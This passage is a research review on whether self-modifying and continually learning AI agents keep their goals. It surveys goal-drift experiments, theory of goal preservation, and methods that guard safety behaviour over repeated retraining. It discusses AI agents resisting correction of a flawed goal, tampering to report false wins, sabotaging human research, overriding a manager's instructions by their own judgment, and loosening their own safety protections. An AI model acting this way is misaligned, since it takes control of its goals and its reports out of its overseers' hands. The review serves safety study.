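All these experiments were about models losing knowledge. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also examined safety in agents that improve themselves. It found that safety declined in models whose weights were updated by training on data they had generated. It also found safety problems in agents that accumulated memories or built new tools while their weights stayed fixed.

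### Values in a text file

An agent can also store its goals as text and read them at the start of each session. Changing one line of a text file leaves the others unchanged, so writing down a new goal doesn't accidentally overwrite an old one. A saved copy takes up about a kilobyte and can restore the file exactly. But the text only affects what the agent does if the model reads it and acts on it.

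*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tests how much written values affect an agent's work, and what happens when the agent can rewrite them. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and spent 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes improving a program. Between sessions, it kept only the code and notes it had saved. In the main experiments, the researchers' software restored the original values and safety rules before every session.

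The researchers based four short value statements on the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who arranges human values along two opposing axes:

- Openness told the agent to prefer bold changes and keep several approaches alive.
- Conservation told it to take the smallest and best-verified step.
- Enhancement told it to beat the standing record.
- Transcendence told it to write for everyone the work might reach, and to take no more than its share of shared resources.

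One control group had a sentence saying the agent had no inherent values. Another had a placebo about as long as the value statements, describing pleasures such as birdsong and winter light.

Across six programming tasks, agents with openness values scored higher than those with no values, and agents with conservation values scored lower. The difference was largest on a contest problem about drawing a fishing net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible, where all ten openness agents scored above all ten conservation agents. Every conservation agent kept a search that treated the sea as a set of columns, while every openness agent switched to a more flexible search.

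The researchers then repeated the fishing problem and let agents edit their values in every session, with the safety rules still locked. The table gives average scores over ten runs per group, on 150 test cases that the agents never saw.

| Starting values | Fixed | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
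| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank by about two thirds, from 60,383 to 20,391. Openness agents got worse and conservation agents got better, while the average over all six groups fell by less than half a percent. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. The scores support this for agents that start with good values, but the conservation agents did better when they could change their values.

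The evidence for the two shifts is moderate, with p-values of 0.009 for openness and 0.045 for conservation. Neither would pass a strict correction for six comparisons. Some of the narrowing may also be due to chance, because the best and worst of six groups tend to land closer to the middle when an experiment is repeated. But the difference between fixed openness and fixed conservation is too consistent to be entirely due to chance.

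The effect on the values themselves is harder to determine. The researchers made only a preliminary reading of the edited statements, and found that most became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. The scores could converge whether an openness agent abandoned its preference for bold changes or kept that line and added pages of advice about fishing nets. Testing the agents on a new task with their edited statements could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers did not do this.

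A change in score doesn't necessarily mean a change in values either. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as strict rules with the same priorities, the average score fell to 559,659, nearly as far as it fell when agents edited the statement themselves. The rewritten version was longer, as the agents' versions tended to be, so length could partly explain both drops.

These values are also closer to working styles than to goals such as preventing fraud. The experiment measured how well the agents' programs caught simulated fish, so it could not show whether an agent would remove a rule that stopped it from doing something harmful. The model's weights never changed, so every version of an agent read its file with the same model. When Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, received the fixed statements, the advantage of openness over conservation disappeared. An agent that retrained its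 weights could therefore keep its file word for word and still act on it differently.

### An earlier agent's record

The record of earlier work can also compete with a written goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated hedge fund, without changing any model's weights. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, told the agent to maximise profit. Messages during the simulation pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions instead. The researchers measured goal drift as

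0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit-focused shares − money in low-emission shares) / total budget.

An agent with 80% of its budget in profit-focused shares and 20% in low-emission shares has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but seven newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with its messages still in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Each model had ten runs, but every run continued the same GPT-4o-mini simulation, so a different simulation might have changed the ranking.

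In another test, the agent was instructed to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly stated that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

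Changing a model's written goal did not always change its behaviour. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent that edits its own goals might likewise keep following the old ones while its earlier work remains in its context.

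All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist such pressure better. The coding agents in the values study avoided part of the problem because each session started without the earlier conversation, though it kept the earlier code and notes.

### Checking each revision

A system could also measure how far each revision has moved from the original. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. In each cycle the model seems to have revised its answers, since the description of the experiment mentions no training of its weights.

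The Goal Drift Index combines four measures of change in the output: meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The index averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, all below the limit of 0.44. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The truthfulness tasks also had 170 violations of the researchers' rules, more than half of them fabrications.

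The low averages partly result from the design, because the system stopped working on a task when the index passed its limit. The paper also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled before the last cycle, 27.5% and 91.5%. Only the second matches its count of 173 out of 189.

Despite its name, the index measures changes in output, which can happen without any change in goals. A program rewritten to run faster might have a different structure and vocabulary but serve the same purpose. But changing "reject this invoice" to "approve this invoice" alters only one word and reverses the decision. A measure of meaning might detect that reversal, but it is only part of the index.

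Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* when an agent that rewrites its own harness should accept a revision. The harness is the prompts, code and tools around a model with fixed weights. Such an agent usually revises itself in response to failures, and a revision that fixes those failures may make the agent fail at tasks it used to complete.

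Let Z be the agent's failure rate and δ the largest average change that a revision may cause on tasks that previously succeeded. Let L be the revision's contribution to overall performance from previously failed tasks. The revision is sure to improve overall performance if

L > (1 − Z)δ.

If the agent fails 20% of the time and δ is 0.05, then L must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Failed tasks make up a fifth of the total, so their average score must rise by more than 0.2. The acceptance rule is stricter than this because it also allows for errors in these estimates.

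The rule limits progress as well as damage. With perfect measurement and the numbers above, it would block every further revision once the agent's average score reached 0.96, because the remaining gains would be too small to offset the possible losses. Cai and colleagues show that an agent can improve further by measuring each revision's actual losses, but verifying gains takes more testing as they get smaller.

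Their guarantee applies to average reward over a fixed range of tasks, so performance can fall on some tasks if it rises enough on others. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions without replay, 3.56% of its answers on four other tasks went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Each accepted version also becomes the standard for judging the next, so an agent could improve on average at every step while drifting steadily from how it first handled some tasks. The rule would also not detect the loss of a goal that the reward never covered.

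Some systems also leave the final decision to people. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, which rewrites an agent's source code, tests the new version against failures that occurred in use, and then asks the user for approval. If the updated agent fails its health checks, MOSS can restore the earlier version.

### How much of this work AI systems do in 2026

AI companies already use their models for much of the research that goes into new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure covers research and development in general, so it doesn't show how much of its own retraining Claude ran.

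OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

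Independent evidence suggests that AI agents are better at engineering than at scientific judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

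## Would an agent that can change itself keep its goals?

In the experiments so far, people decided what the system should aim for and how it would train. A more capable agent might decide for itself whether to accept a change to its weights. Theorists have argued since 2008 that most such agents would want to keep their current goals, which would give them their own reason to use the methods in the earlier sections.

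### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals, whatever they were. An agent chooses actions by their expected results, and a change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. If the change gives it a different goal, it will later work towards something else, which is usually a bad result by the standard of its current goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then acts against everything it had wanted.

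Omohundro describes goals with a utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is. He expects self-improving agents to put their goals in this form, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it can travel in circles forever without ending up better off. Later versions of the agent will also modify themselves, and they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear.

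He allows three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for time spent with a utility function of zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and reveal this desire to deter attackers. The threat is credible only if the change is real, so the agent would still want to retaliate after the danger had passed.

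### Three agents and a chess bug

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, the agent makes two choices at every step. It chooses an action in the world, and it chooses either the utility function or the policy it will use at the next step. (A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.)

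Let u_t be the agent's present utility function and u_{t+1} the one it chooses for the next step. Let π be its present policy and π_{t+1} the next one. After the agent acts and the world responds, the history is h′. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by the value Q that each one tries to maximise:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_t(h′) + γV(h′, π_{t+1})]

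E is the average over the ways the world might respond. V is the value of the remaining future if the policy in the brackets chooses the actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have after that step. The ignorant agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it changes that policy now. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions.

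The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it will play two games, a win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. It wins 80% of its games when it tries. It can use the bug during the first game. If it did, it would still play that game well, but it would have no reason to try in the second. We can suppose it would then move at random and win 10% of the time.

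Each of the three agents expects 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 if it keeps its utility function. They disagree about what happens if they use the bug.

| Agent | Keep the goal | Use the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.89 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent counts the second game as a success because its future self will. The ignorant agent doesn't object to the bug because it expects to go on playing well, so it might use the bug by accident. Only the realistic agent sees that using the bug would make it lose more games and that this matters.

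Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. Every possible observation has some probability in their model, so choosing a successor that would act worse in some situation has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent would therefore not choose it, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, because that does not make its choices worse.

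They call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since the agent is defined as one that predicts correctly and judges outcomes by its present standard. The result is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument depends on both conditions. An agent that lacks either one can lose its goals even if it is otherwise perfectly rational.

Keeping a goal also has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it would have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that would leave the agent's utility function unchanged.

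*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has the goal by the time it would need to act on it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that this is a dispute about words. The agents that worry the commenter care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, so they would object now to a future in which they had stopped caring. These are realistic agents, so the theorem still holds for them, but rationality alone may not be enough to make an agent realistic.

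### When small errors compound

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem when an agent falls slightly short. They studied an agent whose initial policy, including all the self-modifications it will lead to, has a value within ε of the best possible. By step t, the expected loss in future value can be as large as

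min[ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)].

The second term is the most utility any agent can get from that point on, when each step is worth at most 1. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may accept it whenever γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε.

With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can get is 10. Let ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. A change that ruined everything from step 45 onwards would lower the total, as valued at step 1, by 10 × 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.097, which is within the tolerance. The first version can therefore be 99% as good as the best possible agent by its own measure and still lead to a version that achieves nothing. Heavier discounting allows this to happen sooner. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, it could not happen until step 460.

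Tětek and colleagues found that three other kinds of error do not compound in this way:

- If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of 10.
- If its beliefs about what will happen next are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same numbers, that is 1.65.
- If it discounts the future too heavily, the loss depends on the gap between its discount factor and the right one.

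These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An agent with slightly wrong knowledge still makes the best choices according to that knowledge, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse. The error persists, but self-modification does not make it grow. When an agent has several kinds of error at once, any imperfection in its choices can lead to exponential loss.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues show that some agent would do about this badly, but not that a typical one would. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, and that nobody can correct it. They also assume exponential discounting, a future with no fixed end, and a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. An agent that could change itself only slightly, or whose errors were usually much smaller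 than ε, might deteriorate far more slowly.

The result also depends on judging the agent only at the start. If something kept every later version within ε of optimal under the original utility function, the loss at each step would never exceed ε. The theorem measures lost utility, so it covers agents that have become incompetent as well as agents that have acquired different goals.

### Salib's case against self-improvement

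An agent that cares about its goals but can't be sure of preserving them might decide not to improve itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual reasons advanced AI could endanger people: a very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to reliably give it the right goal. He argues that an AI considering whether to build a better AI would face the same danger from it.

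His example is a system, AI1, that people trained to make paper clips. Suppose AI1 builds a stronger system, AI2, and gives it a copy of its own training objective. If the objective rewards each system only for its own clips, AI1 has created a more capable competitor. AI1 could avoid this by making both systems share one objective and one score, or by retraining itself so that it becomes AI2.

Salib thinks this would still fail, because training can teach a system a goal that only correlated with reward. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into clips. AI2, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would make more paper clips, but that would not satisfy AI1's goal of bending metal. Salib cites an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys became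 plentiful, it kept collecting more than it could use. AI1 could copy its written objective exactly, but its learned goals are spread across billions of weights. It would need to understand those weights before it could copy the goals into a system with different weights.

Salib considers two alternatives to retraining. AI1 could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy wanted to maximise the metal that it bent itself, the copies would compete. AI1 could also run on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but adds that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, and that people could notice if an AI started building a chip factory.

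Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its goals. Salib thinks each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, the AI would have no reason to wait. But people can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to solve alignment themselves.

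The prediction has not had a clear test, because the AI systems that do AI research in 2026 work under human direction.

### Replies to Salib

Self-improvement may be worth the risk to an agent even if it hasn't completely solved alignment. Suppose the agent would achieve 10 units of its goal by staying as it is, while an improved version would achieve 50 if it kept the goal and nothing if it lost it. Improvement is then the better bet if the chance of keeping the goal is above 20%. If a successor with the wrong goal would also do 30 units of damage, that chance must be above 50%. Salib's conclusion is strongest when a failed successor would be disastrous, as when AI2 destroys AI1.

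Taking such bets repeatedly would endanger the goal. If each round had an independent 80% chance of preserving it, the goal would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten rounds, even though each bet might have looked worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because their agent knows what each modification will do and can always copy its utility function exactly.

Competition could also push agents to improve themselves. If 99 of 100 agents held back, the next generation would come from the one that didn't, and the others might then have to improve themselves or lose influence. Salib answers that AI systems might cooperate better than people, for example by showing each other their code, and that there may be only a few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building a more capable rival. But the cautious systems would have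 to find one another and act together before a less cautious developer or agent moves ahead.

The reply most relevant to continual learning is that an agent may not notice its goals changing. Salib's argument holds only if the agent knows what its goals are and recognises when an update threatens them. If its goals are hidden in its weights, it may have to infer them from its own behaviour, and its tests could miss a change like the one in the false-invoice example.

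Salib, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, accepts part of this difficulty. He argues that an agent that modifies itself runs the same risk as one that builds a successor, because a changed version would want to keep its new goals and would not change back. He is unsure whether an agent could predict a shift in its values just before it happened and stop improving itself. If it couldn't, it would have more reason to be cautious, but an agent that did not suspect the danger would continue.

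### Changing goals by thinking about them

Omohundro expected agents to clarify their goals in order to protect them. But clarifying conflicting goals can change them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, discusses this as value systematization, a term from Richard Ngo. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions, decide that they all come down to increasing welfare, and then reject any intuition that doesn't fit.

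An agent that runs a company's accounts might start with two goals, to follow its manager's instructions and to prevent fraud. These goals conflict if the manager tells it to pay a false invoice. The agent might conclude that both goals were really ways of serving the company's owners, and from then on ignore any instruction it thought the owners would dislike. Nobody trained it to do that, and it might regard the change as a better understanding of what it had wanted all along.

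The essay gives four reasons why an agent might start to question its highest goals:

- Its goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.
- Its developers encourage it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- It meets a situation in which human preferences are unclear, so it can't follow them without working out what people would want.
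- Its picture of the world changes. An agent that valued conscious welfare might come to doubt that consciousness exists, and would then have to decide what it valued instead.

Until recently, a language model's conclusions about its goals disappeared at the end of a conversation. An agent that learns continually can save them in its memory or weights, and if several copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions can spread to the others. According to the essay, training on the job can also change values without any reflection, much as a person paid by the hour may become less honest about how long the work took.

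The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about how much agents will reflect on their goals. It expresses cautious optimism that training a model's character thoroughly would keep reflection from overturning it, and predicts that people will catch worrying changes more easily if agents reason and store memories in readable text. Some changes to an agent's goals would be improvements, and a method that kept every goal exactly as it was would prevent those along with the harmful ones.

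This possibility doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because their agent starts with a utility function that ranks every outcome. An agent with conflicting goals has no such ranking, so its present values may not determine which revision would count as keeping them.

### How well language models fit the theory

Some experiments have found that language models act to keep their present values when they believe that training will change them. This resembles Omohundro's prediction, but a model might resist a change because it cares about the result, or because it has read many stories in which AI systems do so. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses InstrumentalEval, which tests for six kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts. Other models score each response from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 determines whether it counts as an instance of the behaviour.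 The paper cautions that a high rate does not establish that the model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts.

A language model also has no explicit utility function to copy or protect. Its tendencies can vary with the prompt, as they did when the simulated fund managers stated the right goal but kept the wrong shares. The coding agents rewrote their value statements, which a realistic agent would do only if that served its original values.

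The largest difference is that Everitt and colleagues' agent chooses its next policy directly, while a language model's weights change through gradient steps on a loss that somebody has specified. Even a model that writes its own training notes, as in SEAL, could explain Omohundro's argument perfectly and still lose its goals, because nothing makes the update depend on that explanation.

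## Applying the four methods to a goal over many rounds

An agent's reasons for keeping its goals affect its retraining only if something in the training protects those goals. The four families of methods could provide that protection, but researchers developed them for skills and behaviours that a test set can sample. A goal also applies in situations that nobody has thought to test. An example is the goal of the agent described earlier, which runs a company's accounts and questions false invoices because it wants to prevent fraud.

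### What each method would need

EWC computes each weight's importance from examples, so it would need examples that represent the goal. Given records of the agent rejecting false invoices, EWC would protect the weights behind those rejections. It might not protect weights that matter only when the agent notices inflated expenses, even though both behaviors serve the same goal.

EWC can also give the strongest tendencies the least protection. In the earlier example of a refusal probability that depends on a single number, the Fisher information was 0.09 at a probability of 0.9, and it would be 0.001 at 0.999. If training lowers an agent's probability of objecting to a false invoice from 0.9 to 0.5, the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is 0.22, and the KL divergence that EWC approximates is 0.37. If training lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.024 and the divergence is 0.69. The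 second change is larger, but its penalty is about a ninth of the first.

Replay would need examples that show what the goal requires in new situations. If an agent that wants to prevent fraud and an agent that merely avoids certain phrases would answer every stored example the same way, replay can't favour either. The store would need examples that the two would answer differently, and new ones whenever the self-retraining agent gained a tool or took on a different kind of work.

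Self-generated replay might help preserve the original agent's goals, even if the replayed text is ordinary work that doesn't mention them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a 2026 study, trained small models on a teacher model's answers to 5,000 questions. The questions did not ask for opinions, but the small models still moved towards the teacher's value preferences. If the agent's goals had drifted before it wrote the replay data, the same effect would pass on the drift.

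Quintin Pope considered replay and EWC for this purpose in a GPT-4-era research agenda. He warned that bias can build up in a replay buffer because earlier choices about what to keep influence later ones. He also expected that repeatedly training a model on data it had selected could change what its words mean. The agent could then keep the sentence "I report false invoices" while its idea of a false invoice narrowed.

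Isolation would protect a goal only if the goal were stored in weights that training could leave unchanged. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tried a similar approach with refusals in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They identified the internal features that contributed most to refusing, less than 2% of the total, and used a KL penalty to keep the activity of those features close to what it was in the model's first version. Without the penalty, 500 steps of self-training lowered the refusal rates of three small models from 96–99% to about 70–75%. They report that the penalty preserved refusals with little loss of capability. They also prove that if the anchor loss stays below ε, the average probability of refusing changes by at most a constant times √ε. In practice, this protection depends on the same features continuing to produce the refusals.

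Later training can change which features a behaviour depends on. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from the original Llama model's activations, 69% of its refusals disappeared. After three rounds of training with replayed answers, the model refused essentially all the harmful requests in this test, but removing its new refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. The behaviour had strengthened, but it no longer depended on one direction. A goal that draws on everything the agent understands about its work may be even harder to locate. Even if the agent could isolate the goal, new weights could change how the agent acts on it, and methods that permanently reserve weights could run out of them.

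An anchor would need a trusted earlier version to compare against. If that version overlooked some kinds of fraud, staying close to it would preserve those mistakes. The comparison would also have to include inputs where the goal matters.

### Five protected rounds

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested versions of several of these methods over repeated rounds. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and then, for some methods, on finance and science. Their safety score, which averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, started at 91.4.

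| Method | Safety score after 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | Not reported |
| EWC | 52.1 | Not reported |
| 10% safety examples in each round | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor combines ideas from all four families. It uses Fisher information from 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety, and limits movement along them. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on those examples. After each round, it tests the refusal rate and replays safety examples if the rate has fallen more than 5% below the original.

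This is good evidence that protection can slow the loss of safety behaviour, although the score still fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points in every round. The output penalty compares each version only with the one before it, so it never pulls the model back towards the first version. The refusal test does compare with the first version, but it can't detect a loss of truthfulness or an increase in bias.

### How small losses add up

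Nobody has measured how much of a goal survives each round of retraining, so these figures are illustrative. If each round preserves 99% of a tendency and nothing restores the rest, 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per round, 90% is left. SafeAnchor kept about 97.8% of its score per round on average, and at that rate about a tenth would be left after 100 rounds.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also describes safety as eroding further with each step of self-training. But the decline need not be smooth. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes safety as a basin in the space of possible weights, with sharp edges where refusals collapse. In one comparison, after their gentlest training on Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success rose by less than four percentage points, but their measure of the basin's size fell by 17%. A model could therefore pass its refusal tests for many rounds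 while moving closer to an edge.

Drift can also be random. Suppose each round moves a goal by a random amount with a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The changes partly cancel, but the variance of the total change still grows by s² each round, so after 100 rounds the goal is typically √100 × s, or 10s, from its starting point. Comparing each version only with the last can keep s small, but it can't stop this growth.

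Suppose instead that each round also pulls the goal a tenth of the way back to the first version:

new g = 0.9 × old g + random change.

The variance V levels off when V = 0.81V + s². The typical distance is then √(s²/0.19), or about 2.3s, however many rounds follow.

The pull works less well against a steady push in one direction, such as a reward that always favours paying invoices quickly. If each round pushes the goal by b, the goal moves 100b in 100 rounds without the pull. With the pull, it levels off at 10b, because removing a tenth of that distance each round cancels the b that the push adds. The losses in the SafeAnchor experiment look more like a steady push than random drift, since the score fell five times in a row.

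### What the pull costs

A pull on the whole model would limit learning in the same way. Suppose each round teaches the agent one unit of a useful skill.

| Pull towards the first version per round | Random drift after 100 rounds | Skill gained after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10s | 100 units |
| 1% | 6.6s | 63 units |
| 10% | 2.3s | 10 units |
| 50% | 1.2s | 2 units |

A pull of 10% cuts random drift by about three quarters but cuts the skill by nine tenths. With the same pull, a lesson the agent learned once and never practised again would fade to 35% of its original strength after ten rounds.

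The agent could avoid much of this drawback by applying the pull only to its goal. For example, a KL penalty only on inputs that involve fraud would leave the agent freer to change how it writes code. But the agent would have to know which inputs involve the goal, and some new skills would give it good reasons to change its answers on those inputs.

### The same behaviour with a different goal

Every method here protects something measurable, such as weights, outputs or answers to stored examples. An agent could keep all of these nearly constant on its tests and still change in other situations. Sahoo and colleagues' drift measure has the same limit because it tracks outputs.

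Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a case where the tests missed a real change. He fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and used questions to test whether they would seek extra resources, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, behaviour and internal measurements shifted together as the harmful share rose.

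Qwen3.5-9B reasons before answering. Its internal measurements also shifted steadily, but its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model's answers shifted too. The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still appeared to mask about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though that estimate is less certain.

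A replay or anchoring method that checked this model only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing to correct. The change would appear if someone later switched reasoning off to save money. Kaplan also describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Replaying conversations about fraud could likewise fail to protect how an agent handles payments.

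Stable behaviour is better evidence that an agent has kept its goal than stable statements of that goal. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, and found clarity, curiosity and honesty among the values in every model's prompts. GPT-4o kept these words through more than 100 rewrites, but a blind judge could not tell its changes apart, so its prompts had changed very little in substance. The paper also cautions that stable stated values do not guarantee aligned behaviour.

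### A successor that understands more

Training that makes an agent more capable can change what the agent thinks its goal requires. Suppose the first version approves a certain payment with probability 0.95 because it doesn't recognise a complicated fraud. A later version understands the scheme and rejects the payment with probability 0.95. The KL divergence between them on this decision is 2.65. The divergence would be the same if the first version had correctly rejected the payment with probability 0.95 and a corrupted successor approved it with probability 0.95.

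An anchor therefore resists better understanding and a changed goal alike, and so does replaying the first version's answers. People could replace the outdated answers with better ones, but they would have to decide which changes were improvements. If the agent decided instead, it would rely on the understanding that the training had just changed.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) connects this to older theoretical work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate. An agent that could simulate what its successor would do in every case would already have much of the successor's ability. The results of the older work hold only under particular assumptions about how the agent reasons.

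A weaker version might still serve as a judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots matter less when it compares ratings of a model before and after a change, because constant errors cancel. But the comparison misses a change that falls entirely within the blind spots, as in the complicated fraud, where the first version would rate both decisions acceptable.

### An agent that can edit its protection

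An agent that controlled its own training could also change the methods that protect its goal. It could set λ to zero, drop examples from the replay store, or replace the original anchor with a newer version.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that this separates self-modifying agents from ordinary continual learning, which usually treats the learning procedure as fixed or leaves it to someone outside the system. They propose that each self-edit pass two tests, one for usefulness and one for whether people can still correct the agent afterwards. They add that these tests offer no protection if the agent can rewrite them, so something outside the agent has to enforce them, such as a separate approval system or protected hardware.

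Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would have no reason to remove a protection that its goal depended on. A less perfect agent might misjudge the risk, and it would have a reason to loosen the protection, since doing so lets it gain more skill. In the table above, lowering the pull from 10% to 1% raises the skill gained from 10 units to 63. An agent that judged edits by task performance could loosen the protection a little at a time, because each step would look like an improvement.

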